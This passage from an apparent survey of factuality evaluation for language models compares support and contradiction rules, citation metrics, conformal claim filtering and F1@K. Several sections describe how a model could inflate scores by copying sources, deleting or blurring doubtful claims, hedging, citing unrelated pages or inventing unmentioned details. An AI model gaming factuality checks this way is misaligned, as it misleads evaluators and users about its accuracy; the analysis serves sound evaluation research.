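| Share of evidence found | Support rule | Contradiction rule | Without neutral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 45% | 36% | 91% | 80% |
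| 10% | 8% | 98% | 80% |

As the search gets worse, the support score falls towards 0% and the contradiction score rises towards 100%. Developers who replaced a good search engine with a bad one would therefore raise their model's contradiction score. The score that excludes neutral claims stays at the correct figure, which is the best argument for using it.

That argument depends on sources refuting false claims as often as they confirm true ones. They probably don't, because a page that gives a bridge's opening year will confirm the right year and contradict a wrong one, but few pages will contradict an invented engineer. We can test how much this matters using the figures for the most obscure subjects in LLMpedia, where 56% of claims were supported, 1% contradicted and 43% neutral. Two quite different sets of 100 claims would produce these figures:

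- 98 claims are true and 2 are false. Wikipedia confirms 56 of the true ones and contradicts 1 of the false ones.
- 80 claims are true and 20 are false. Wikipedia again confirms 56 of the true ones and contradicts 1 of the false ones.

The score without neutral claims is 98% in both cases, although one claim in five is false in the second. Because the share of contradicted claims stays steady, Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation just can't verify the model's knowledge. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if the model invented more details that Wikipedia didn't cover.

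The verdicts give a range for the share of claims that are true. If the source and the verifier are right, every supported claim is true and every contradicted claim is false. The share therefore lies between the support score, where every neutral claim counts as false, and the contradiction score, where every neutral claim counts as true. For these obscure subjects, the range runs from 56% to 99%. A better source narrows it by leaving fewer claims neutral.

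A checker can also search again before it rejects a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson designed VeriTrail for answers that a model produces in several steps, such as a book summary built from summaries of shorter passages. The checker starts with the texts closest to the final answer and works back towards the book. If it finds no support for a claim, it may have overlooked the right sentence, so it searches the sources of every text it has just checked, including those in which it found nothing useful. It rejects the claim after a set number of failures in a row, or sooner if it runs out of text. With a higher limit, it wrongly rejects fewer true claims, but each check is more expensive.

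A verifier needs to find the relevant passage as well as the right page. Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the same claims with different amounts of evidence and measured F1 averaged over the three verdicts. When the models received only the passage that the annotators had relied on, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77. When they received extracts from up to ten pages, including that passage, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. Even the stronger models' scores fell, from 0.77 to 0.70 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.75 to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.

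Bad evidence seems to affect neutral verdicts most. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.59 on claims without enough evidence when it used the annotators' evidence, and 0.16 when it searched for its own. For refuted claims, F1 fell only from 0.74 to 0.69.

When the source is silent, some verifiers also rely on the answer they are supposed to be checking. Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer to the prompt, and told the models to use them only to work out what the claim referred to. Before this addition, with the annotators' passage as evidence, one open Japanese model, LLM-jp-4, called 54% of claims supported, close to the correct share. With the question and answer added, it called 93% supported. The other three open models showed a similar bias, while the two commercial models changed much less. A verifier with this bias will pass most neutral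 claims under the support rule, which removes the main difference between the rules.

### How often neutral claims turn out to be true

Few studies check whether neutral claims are true, partly because checking claims by hand is expensive (about $7.50 per claim in the Japanese study). Existing estimates range from about 10% to more than 40%.

The low figure is FActScore's 3 true claims out of 30, and the hallucinations of the 2020 summarisers were correct about as rarely.

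The high figure comes from LLMpedia. Of the 1,000 subjects in the random sample, 433 had no Wikipedia page, so checking against Wikipedia alone would have left every claim about them neutral. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 vetted sites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies, and found usable pages on 311 of these subjects. The pages supported 57.6% of the claims about those 311 subjects and contradicted 0.6%. Even if every claim about the remaining 122 subjects were false, about 41% of the claims about the 433 subjects would still be supported.

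These estimates come from different models and involve different kinds of silence. The FActScore claims were about people with Wikipedia pages. Such a page would include many of the true facts about the person, so a claim's absence from it is some evidence against the claim. When Wikipedia has no page on a subject, its silence is almost no evidence about whether an individual claim is true.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) give an estimate between the two in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which compares five ways of training models to be more accurate. They scored the models' biographies with VeriScore, first using web search and then only the person's Wikipedia page. The average support score for Llama 3.1 8B, the model without any of this training, fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The scores of the other models that wrote full answers also fell by about 20 points.

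Llama's biographies contained about 28 claims each. Web search supported 12.0 of these and Wikipedia 5.5, so the web must have supported at least 6.5 of the roughly 22 claims that Wikipedia didn't, or about three in ten. Web support doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, and the other claims could be true without any page confirming them. The checker may also have missed support that was on the Wikipedia page, because it used a keyword search to pick out short passages.

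Changing the source also changed the ranking. Two of the trained models scored below the original Llama with web search and above it with Wikipedia, although only one of the two leads was statistically significant. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the source of the evidence affects the scores more than the training method does.

A verifier may fail to recognise support even when it has the right evidence. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims using the web results retrieved for each one, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They counted a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it. Among the claims on which the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so the evidence supported about a third of the rejected claims.

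Because the errors are so lopsided, the support score is too low. If the same rates applied to Llama's biographies, we would expect 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones to have support, which would raise the score from about 35% to 57%. This correction is rough because the sample mixed six models and two kinds of task. The researchers also gave the same label only 78% of the time, and the sample left out the claims on which they disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

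VeriScore's errors were more even when it used Wikipedia passages. It was correct on 76% of the claims it accepted and 78% of those it rejected. A correction that suits one source may therefore be wrong for another.

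## Requiring a citation that backs each statement

An answer's score can change with the source used to check it, as it did when Amatya and colleagues switched from web search to Wikipedia. One way to decide which source to use is to have the model cite a page for each statement. The checker then reads only that page and passes the statement only if the page supports it. Researchers call this property *attribution*.

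Attribution is the strictest form of the support rule. Suppose a search returns two pages about the footbridge, and only the city's page gives the opening year. A model writes that the bridge opened in 1987 but cites the other page, a newspaper report about the cracks. The statement passes a support check against both pages but fails an attribution check. A statement with no citation also fails the attribution check. Let *a* be the number of an answer's *n* statements that have a citation backing them, and *s* the number that are supported. If the support check uses all the cited pages, *a* cannot be larger than *s*, so the attribution score *a*/*n* is never higher than the support score *s*/*n*.

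Citations also make checking cheaper, because an annotator can read one page instead of searching for evidence. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a cost of about $1 for each combination of question, answer and cited page, compared with about $7.50 per claim in the Japanese study of online rumours.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if the system supplies passages *P* with it and an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

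The test applies to what a statement means in context. In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". The statement to check is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The cited Wikipedia passage doesn't give his age, but it gives his birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). A listener can work out his age from these dates, so the statement passes.

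Other inferences are more debatable. In one example, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know which films make up the trilogy and assume all three times are for the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a difficult case because background knowledge varies from person to person.

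Human annotators judge whether they can understand all of a statement and whether the source fully supports all of it. The statement is attributable only if it passes both tests. A statement too garbled to interpret therefore fails, although a contradiction check would probably pass it.

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, used an automatic version called AutoAIS, in which an NLI model replaces the annotators. The model outputs 1 if the cited passage supports the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A system's score is the share of its answers that get a 1. The usual NLI model has 11 billion parameters and is called TRUE, like the benchmark. Its training data includes SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and VitaminC.

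AutoAIS can be too lenient or too strict. *RARR* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.74 between AutoAIS scores and human ones, but AutoAIS tended to accept sentences that people had rejected. In *ExpertQA* (2023), which uses questions written by experts, the statements AutoAIS accepted were mostly attributable, but it rejected many that people had accepted. Its NLI model needed evidence for every part of a claim, while the annotators filled small gaps from general knowledge.

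### Citation recall and citation precision

An answer of several sentences can have too few citations or too many. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores these problems separately. Models answer questions using 100-word passages and can cite up to three for each sentence. TRUE then checks whether the cited passages support the sentence.

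- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, read together, support the whole sentence.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

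Citation recall is the attribution score *a*/*n*, with each sentence counted as one statement. Despite its name, it does not measure how many of the relevant facts an answer includes.

Suppose a model writes three sentences about the footbridge and gives four citations. The city's page includes the opening year but not the designer. A newspaper report describes the 2019 closure and the reason for it. A tourist leaflet describes only the view.

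| Sentence | Cited page | Supports the sentence alone? | Sentence's recall | Citation's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1987 | City page | yes | 1 | 1 |
| It closed for six months in 2019 after an inspector found cracks | Newspaper | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (same sentence) | Leaflet | no | | 0 |
| A local engineer designed it | City page | no | 0 | 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3 and citation precision is 2/4. The leaflet is unnecessary because the newspaper alone supports the second sentence. Dropping the leaflet would raise precision to 2/3 and leave recall unchanged. Also dropping the sentence about the engineer would raise both scores to 1.

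ALCE does not penalise every unnecessary citation. If the leaflet had also described the closure and the cracks in full, it would have counted as precise. Gao and colleagues chose this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

The metric is less fair to pages that support only part of a sentence. If the leaflet mentioned that the bridge closed in 2019 but gave no reason, a person might call it partial support, but ALCE would count it as irrelevant. Now suppose a sentence cites one page that gives the dates of the closure and two that each give cracks as the cause. If we remove either page about the cracks, the remaining two pages still support the sentence, so ALCE marks both pages about the cracks as irrelevant. Precision is then 1/3, although the sentence needs one of them.

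Gao and colleagues found that ALCE agreed with human judgements on 85% of sentences for recall and 78% of citations for precision. About a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant were relevant. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports results under both ALCE and its own revised metric. In one set-up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching from ALCE to the revised metric raised citation recall from 23.7 to 26.1 and citation precision from 39.5 to 72.3. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which definition was used.

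### Keeping contradiction as a separate verdict

ALCE gives a sentence the same score whether the cited page contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Yue and colleagues' checker, AttrScore, separates the two cases. It labels a statement *attributable* if the cited page fully supports it, *contradictory* if it conflicts with the page, and *extrapolatory* if the page doesn't contain enough information to judge it. These labels mean the same as supported, contradicted and neutral.

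In one of their examples, an answer gives Germany's 2020 unemployment rate as 4.31% but cites a page that gives 3.81%, so it is contradictory. In another, an answer gives the highest average price of a gallon of gas in the US as $6.34, in California. The cited news article gives a national average of $4.865 and mentions that gas costs more than $5 in ten states, but it has no figure for California, so the answer is extrapolatory.

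The extrapolatory label also covers pages on the wrong subject. Yue and colleagues created some of these cases by swapping the cited page. For a statement that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side, they substituted an article about the Old English letter thorn. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) uses four labels and separates "irrelevant" pages like this one from "insufficient" pages like the article about gas prices.

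A checker that labels contradicted and unsupported statements separately can apply either rule. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) merges AttrScore's "contradictory" and "extrapolatory" labels into "not attributable", which gives the support rule. Merging "extrapolatory" with "attributable" instead would give the contradiction rule, under which the California price would pass. The paper also compares AttrScore with TRUE and MiniCheck on three datasets; MiniCheck did best on one and TRUE on the other two.

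*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations organised by NIST. Systems receive a sentence from a medical answer, such as one suggesting that melatonin might help lower cortisol levels, and some papers already known to support it. They have to find up to three more papers that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it, from a collection of 26.8 million abstracts. If they find both kinds, they must list the contradicting papers first.

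Checking for contradiction differs from checking a citation because the answer may not cite the contradicting paper. A check limited to the cited paper would miss a later trial with the opposite result.

Papers that contradict a claim are hard to find. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from GE HealthCare. The team first tested search methods on a smaller set of scientific claims. They scored each method by how high it ranked the first correct paper, with 1 meaning that a correct paper always came first. Methods that search by similarity of meaning scored as low as 0.023 on contradicting papers, because a paper that finds an effect and one that finds none are on the same topic. A keyword search scored 0.750.

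Their final system retrieves 1,000 abstracts by keyword, keeps sentences that contain one of 23 negative patterns, such as "no evidence of", and passes these to an NLI model. It came second among the teams at finding contradictions. The filter is likely to miss contradictions that contain no negative wording, such as a page that gives 4,000 walkers a day when the claim is 9,000.

In a second task, systems write an answer of up to 250 words with up to three citations per sentence. Three of the measures are:

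- *citation coverage*, the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation;
- *citation support rate*, the share of citations that support their sentence;
- *citation contradict rate*, the share of citations that contradict their sentence.

The footbridge answer would score 2/3, 2/4 and 0/4. Coverage resembles ALCE's citation recall, except that assessors judge each citation separately. If two pages each support half of a sentence, ALCE joins the pages and counts the sentence as supported, but here the sentence has no supporting citation.

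### Measurements on search assistants and research agents

Yue and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which the cited pages fully supported only 52% of the statements from search assistants such as New Bing and PerplexityAI.

GE HealthCare's system had a citation coverage of 98.8% in the TREC evaluation, third among 50 runs, and a contradict rate of zero. The system retrieved papers before writing and gave GPT-4o an example answer with citations throughout. In the team's own tests, adding this example raised coverage from 50% to 100%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier assistants' 52%, because the TREC systems wrote short answers from research abstracts and had to cite something for every sentence, while the earlier assistants answered general questions from the open web.

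*The Wisdom of the Loudest* audits Reddit Answers, a public product that combines users' comments into a single reply, with some quotations and a list of source threads. The researchers split its replies into single claims and gave 2,000 of them to two verifiers, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini. The verifiers checked each claim against three sets of comments: those quoted in the reply, those listed as sources but not quoted, and the eight most similar unused comments from the retrieved threads.

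MiniCheck found no support in any of these sets for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o mini found none for 11.0%. Both verifiers flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. These figures use the ordinary support rule, under which a claim could pass because of a comment that the reply never showed. A strict attribution check would accept only the comments cited for the claim, so at least as many claims would fail with the same verifier.

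MiniCheck flagged 79% of the claims that GPT-4o mini flagged, but GPT-4o mini flagged only 30% of those that MiniCheck flagged, so much of the difference comes from claims that only MiniCheck rejected. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42 for quoted comments and 0.09 for comments the reply had not used.

Neither the verifiers' individual rates nor their overlap establishes the true rate for Reddit Answers. Both verifiers can reject the same supported claim or accept the same unsupported one, so the true rate could be below 8.7% or above 31.1%.

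We can use MiniCheck's accuracy to see how much room for error this leaves. Let *r* be the true share of unsupported claims, *d* the share of those that MiniCheck flags, and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. The rate it reports is then

`rd + (1 − r)f`

MiniCheck's balanced accuracy of 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact means that *d* − *f* is 0.548 there. If this also held for Reddit Answers, a reported rate of 28.8% would imply that

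`r = (0.288 − f) / 0.548`

The true rate would be 16% if MiniCheck wrongly flagged 20% of the supported claims, and 34% if it wrongly flagged 10%. Both cases fit the same balanced accuracy and reported rate. To reliably estimate the true rate from a reported one, we need to know how often the checker flags supported claims and how often it misses unsupported ones, measured on hand-labelled claims from the same product.

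Comparisons between subjects may be more reliable. Finance had the highest unsupported rate under both verifiers, at 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o mini.

An assistant that can search the web doesn't always do so. The same researchers gave 1,000 of their advice questions to two OpenAI models that could choose whether to search. GPT-4o mini searched on 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 on 20.0%. Answers written without a search have no retrieved page to cite, so most would fail an attribution check even if they were correct.

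Research agents, which run many searches and then write a report, make citations harder to track. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explores a collection of documents, proposes findings and passes each one to a separate verifier. The verifier can search the same documents and the web, but it doesn't see the agent's reasoning. The system also removes the citations from each finding so that their presence doesn't influence the verdict. The verifier therefore applies the ordinary support rule. It can approve a finding because of a page the agent never cited, so someone still has to check the citations in the finished report.

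### What citation scores reward

The easiest way to get a high citation score is to copy the source. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the top search result as its answer and cited it. Its citation recall and precision were both 99.4, compared with a recall of 73.6 for ChatGPT. Copying only the first two sentences scored 98.7. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness separately, which makes this copying detectable. The two-sentence answers contained 18.9% of the expected short answers, while ChatGPT's contained 40.4%.

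Answers that move away from the source's wording can lose points even when they are right. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer explanatory questions either from retrieved passages or from memory, and then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence written from memory. The answers from memory covered 18.6% of the expected claims, compared with 12.0% for those written from passages, but their citation recall was 15.5, compared with 51.1. Many of their sentences were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage closely enough to be matched with one.

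Selecting answers by their citation score can also make the score less accurate. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, as scored automatically by ALCE. In a sample of factual questions, this raised recall by 8.6 points according to ALCE but by only 4.6 points according to human annotators.

Adding citations can also help, especially under TREC's coverage measure, which requires only one supporting citation per sentence. Suppose each citation has a 60% chance of supporting its sentence, independently of the others. Expected coverage is then 60% with one citation per sentence and about 94% with three (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). The support rate is 60% in both cases, which is a good reason to report it alongside coverage.

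A high score doesn't show that the cited pages are right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, and Bohnet and colleagues see it as an advantage that annotators don't have to judge whether a claim is true. In another test case, Yue and colleagues edited the passage about the thorn to name John instead of Paul. The correct answer, Paul, then counted as contradictory, and the false answer, John, would have been attributable.

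The score also doesn't show that the page is typical of the available evidence. Reddit Answers mostly selects comments that other users have voted up. Only 0.53% of the comments it selected had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments in the threads. An answer can cite a comment that really does support a claim and still leave out the replies that dispute it.

The cited page may not be the basis of the answer. Bohnet and colleagues tested some systems that wrote an answer without searching, then used the question and answer together as a search query and cited a passage that contained the answer. If the passage supports the answer, the citation scores the same as one to a page the model read before writing. A reader can still use the citation to verify the claim, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer.

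A contradiction check on the cited pages would be much easier to pass. All three sentences in the footbridge answer would pass, including the one about the engineer, and so would all four citations. TREC's contradict rate has the same weakness, since citations to unrelated papers would keep it at zero. A model could cite the article about the letter thorn for every sentence it wrote about the footbridge and still get a perfect score, unless the NLI model misclassified the unrelated text as a contradiction.

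## Omission and vagueness

Dropping the sentence about the engineer raised both citation scores for the footbridge answer to 1. Deletion is just as effective at raising scores under the support and contradiction rules, because both apply only to claims the answer contains. If *k* of an answer's *n* claims pass, removing one that fails changes the score from *k*/*n* to *k*/(*n* − 1). The first footbridge answer scored 2/4 under the support rule. Without the claims about the engineer and the 9,000 walkers, it scores 2/2, but the reader learns only that the bridge opened in 1987 and once closed for a while.

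A model can also make a doubtful claim vaguer instead of omitting it, which is harder to notice because the answer still covers the same subjects.

### Why a vaguer claim is safer

Suppose claim A implies claim B, so that B is true whenever A is. "The bridge opened in 1987" implies "the bridge opened in the 1980s", for example. Two results follow:

- If the source supports A, it also supports B. Whatever makes A true makes B true as well.
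- If the source contradicts B, it also contradicts A. If A and the source could both be true, B would be true along with them, and the source rules that out.

The second result also means that if the source doesn't contradict A, it doesn't contradict B. So replacing a claim with a weaker one it implies never turns a pass into a fail under either rule. This also holds for the looser definitions, based on whether a claim is very likely or very unlikely given the source, because a claim can't be more probable than something it implies.

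The table applies this to four claims about the bridge's opening, each weaker than the one above it. The last column is for a page that describes people walking across the bridge but gives no dates.

| Claim | Page gives 1987 | Page gives 1985 | Page gives 1992 | Page gives no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened on 3 May 1987 | neutral | contradicted | contradicted | neutral |
| It opened in 1987 | supported | contradicted | contradicted | neutral |
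| It opened in the 1980s | supported | supported | contradicted | neutral |
| It opened at some point | supported | supported | supported | supported |

"It opened at some point" passes everywhere, even when the model has the decade wrong.

The two rules differ most in the last column. Only the least specific claim passes the support rule there, so a model without evidence for a date has to be vague to pass. All four claims pass the contradiction rule, including the one that gives an exact day. A model scored by that rule needs to be vague only about things the source might mention and can be specific about everything else.

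Shortening a claim can make it stronger. If a page states that nobody fell from the bridge in 2019, removing "in 2019" produces a claim that the page doesn't support. A verifier may also accept a precise claim that matches the source's wording but wrongly reject a vaguer paraphrase.

### Giving credit for detail

Most question-answering tests accept answers at only one level of detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a test called GRANOLA that accepts several levels and gives more credit for more precise answers. For example, the accepted answers for Fiona Lewis's birthplace are, from most to least precise, Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A language model wrote such lists for 12,452 questions, using short descriptions from the public database Wikidata. The researchers checked 358 of the answers by hand and found them all correct, though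 a few were in the wrong order or trivial, as "Earth" would be for anyone's birthplace.

An answer is *accurate* if it matches anything on the list. Its *informativeness* is

`exp(−λ(i − 1))`

where *i* is the position of the matching answer and λ controls how quickly credit falls. A wrong answer gets 0. Suppose the list for the bridge's opening contains the day, the year, the decade and, as a trivial fourth entry, "at some point". A model has a 30% chance of being right about the day, 80% about the year and 95% about the decade. With λ set to 0.5, we would expect these scores:

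| Answer | Expected accuracy | Expected informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 1987 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1987 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| The 1980s | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| At some point | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Scoring on accuracy alone favours the empty answer, but rewarding informativeness as well favours the year. The best level of detail still depends on λ, and with λ at 2 the model would do best to guess the day. The value of a precise answer can't be determined from the source, so someone has to choose it.

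Yona and colleagues found that models tend to be too precise. When they asked ChatGPT for the birth date of a man named Mark Bils, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. All three were wrong, but the year was right. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and uses a language model to find what they have in common, which here is "1958".

Accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by nearly 20 points with DRAG, but by only about 5 points with ordinary generation, which rarely produced such answers. Allowing the medium-sized model to output "I don't know" cut its wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%, about as much as DRAG did, but left up to 20% of the questions unanswered. DRAG left 7% unanswered, and another 20% of its answers were correct but coarser than the original reference.

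Accuracy with DRAG also held up for obscure subjects when coarser answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may be guesswork. A model can often guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person.

### Deleting claims until the rest are safe

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) turn deletion into a method with a statistical guarantee. They call an answer correct if a reference text entails it, which is the support rule. For example, if the reference text gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, then the answer "Kentucky" is correct, and so is an answer that makes no claims.

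Their method uses *conformal prediction*, which sets a threshold from labelled examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate, α. The version that deletes claims works as follows:

1. A language model answers *n* calibration questions. A program splits the answers into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. People label each claim as supported or not.
3. For each answer, the program records the highest score that any unsupported claim received.
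4. It sorts these *n* values from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. In new answers, it keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

If the new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions, the probability that all remaining claims in an answer are supported is at least 1 − α. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the position is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. The threshold is then the highest score of any unsupported claim in the 30 answers, so one confident error can make the method delete most claims from later answers.

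The same procedure would work with the contradiction rule if the labels counted only contradicted claims as errors. Each calibration answer would then have fewer errors, so the threshold would fall or stay the same. The method would keep at least as many claims, but the guarantee would cover only contradictions, so an answer could still confidently name an invented engineer.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 hand-labelled answers for each of three tasks. They counted opinions as acceptable and unverifiable claims as errors. The method raised the share of biographies without errors from about 25% to about 80%, and removed about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it raised the share of answers without errors by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims.

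The amount that survives depends on how well the scores separate good claims from bad ones. It also depends on how many bad claims the model makes, as *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) points out. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the method to models that decide for themselves whether to search again before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With a 95% target, the results were as follows:

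| Model | Questions | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38.7% | 27.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21.0% | 11.8% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60.2% | 39.1% | 94.6% |

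On Natural Questions, GPT-6 Luna met the target easily because an empty answer counts as fully supported. After filtering, about 83% of its answers were empty and another 15% were non-empty and fully supported, so its official success rate was about 98%. Before any deletion, 65% of its answers were fully supported and none were empty. The filter therefore raised the official success rate while cutting the share of questions with a fully supported, non-empty answer from 65% to 15%.

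A better confidence score might have kept more claims. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages, but a false claim can be very similar to a passage on the same subject. Each model also judged its own claims, so small differences between the two models mean little.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose measures that expose this problem in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* One is the share of answers that still contain a claim after filtering. Another, *sufficient correctness*, measures whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also compute a version of sufficient correctness that includes only answers that were sufficient before filtering, so that poor original answers don't count against the filter.

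They also found that the guarantee can fail when the test claims differ from the calibration claims. A threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims sometimes missed its target on a smaller model's claims, especially in mathematics. Adding plausible false claims to the test answers caused further failures. Including enough similar false claims in the calibration answers restored the target level but left many more answers empty. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off between reliability and the amount of text kept in answers built from a series of searches.

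### Weakening claims instead of deleting them

When an answer consists of a single claim, deleting that claim leaves no answer. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead makes doubtful claims vaguer. The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. It starts with the most common answer and adds the other groups one at a time, closest first. For example, if the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016. At each step, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers included so far and excludes the rest. The method then uses a set of calibration questions to determine how vague the claims must be to reach a given accuracy.

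Accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, as the vagueness result predicts. The researchers report that a small Llama 3 model became more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which GPT-4o had scored 38.2%. But they had changed the grading instructions to avoid penalizing vaguer answers, so they were comparing vague answers from the Llama model with specific answers from GPT-4o.

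They also trained a model to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at all three levels shown. For the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it first kept the full date, then gave only the year, and at the highest level shown wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a common birthdate. The last version is close to useless, and the original claim doesn't imply it, so the guarantee about weaker claims no longer applies.

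All of the researchers' rewriters raised FActScores for biographies. The scores included only claims that had passed the Core filter, which offers some protection against trivial claims.

Models can also express doubt with a hedge, as in "the bridge may have opened in 1987". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme note that methods for splitting and checking claims often overlook hedging. The score then depends on what the splitter does with the sentence. Suppose an answer contains two correct claims and two hedged guesses, both wrong:

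- If the splitter removes the hedges and keeps the claims, the answer scores 2/4, the same as if the model had stated the guesses as facts.
- If it discards the hedged sentences, the answer scores 2/2. The wrong guesses cost nothing, though correct ones would also have earned nothing.
- If it keeps the hedges, the verifier has to judge whether the bridge *may* have opened in 1987, and a source that gives no date could be enough to support that.

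If a filter keeps only verifiable claims, as VeriScore's does, a model that hedges everything it is unsure of could get a high score based only on its safest claims.

### Counting supported facts against a target

A simple way to discourage short answers is to require a certain number of supported facts. *Recall at K* is

`min(1, s/K)`

where *s* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the target. *F1@K* combines this with factual precision, *P* = *s*/*n*, by taking their harmonic mean, `2PR/(P + R)`, where *R* is recall at K. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low.

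Suppose one model writes 8 claims about the footbridge, all supported, and another writes 30, of which 20 are supported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1@20 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 claims, 8 supported | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 30 claims, 20 supported | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The longer answer scores higher if *K* is 20, but the shorter one does if *K* is 8. Researchers often set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding or removing a model can change the scores of all the others.

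Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with values of *K* taken from different groups of models. The score of the untrained Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.442 when *K* was 5 to 0.331 when it was 29. They kept *K* at 20, but adding one more model to their comparison would have raised it to 23. The ranking would have barely changed, but the only statistically significant improvement in F1@K for a model that wrote full answers would have disappeared.

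F1@K does penalize extreme brevity. One model in the study wrote one-sentence biographies that averaged 0.4 supported claims each. It had the highest precision of the six models, at 0.374, but its F1@20 was about 0.04, compared with 0.370 for the untrained Llama.

Recall at K doesn't check which facts an answer includes. With K set to 20, twenty supported facts about a footbridge's paint would earn full recall even if the user had asked why the bridge closed. A vague claim also gets as much credit as a precise one, unless the precise claim splits into more facts. Recall also depends on what counts as support. If we counted every claim that the source doesn't contradict, a model could get a perfect F1@20 by inventing 20 details about the footbridge that the source doesn't mention.

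### Listing the facts an answer needs

A stricter measure of omission starts with a list of what the answer should contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists in FACTS Multimodal, a set of about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed relevant facts and marked some as essential. A language model judge then checks whether the answer includes the essential facts (*coverage*) and whether it avoids contradicting the listed facts, the image and common knowledge (*no-contradiction*). An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

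One question asks what a locomotive is and when it was introduced. The model identified it but gave the wrong year, so it covered one of the two essential facts and contradicted the other. In another example, a description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature.

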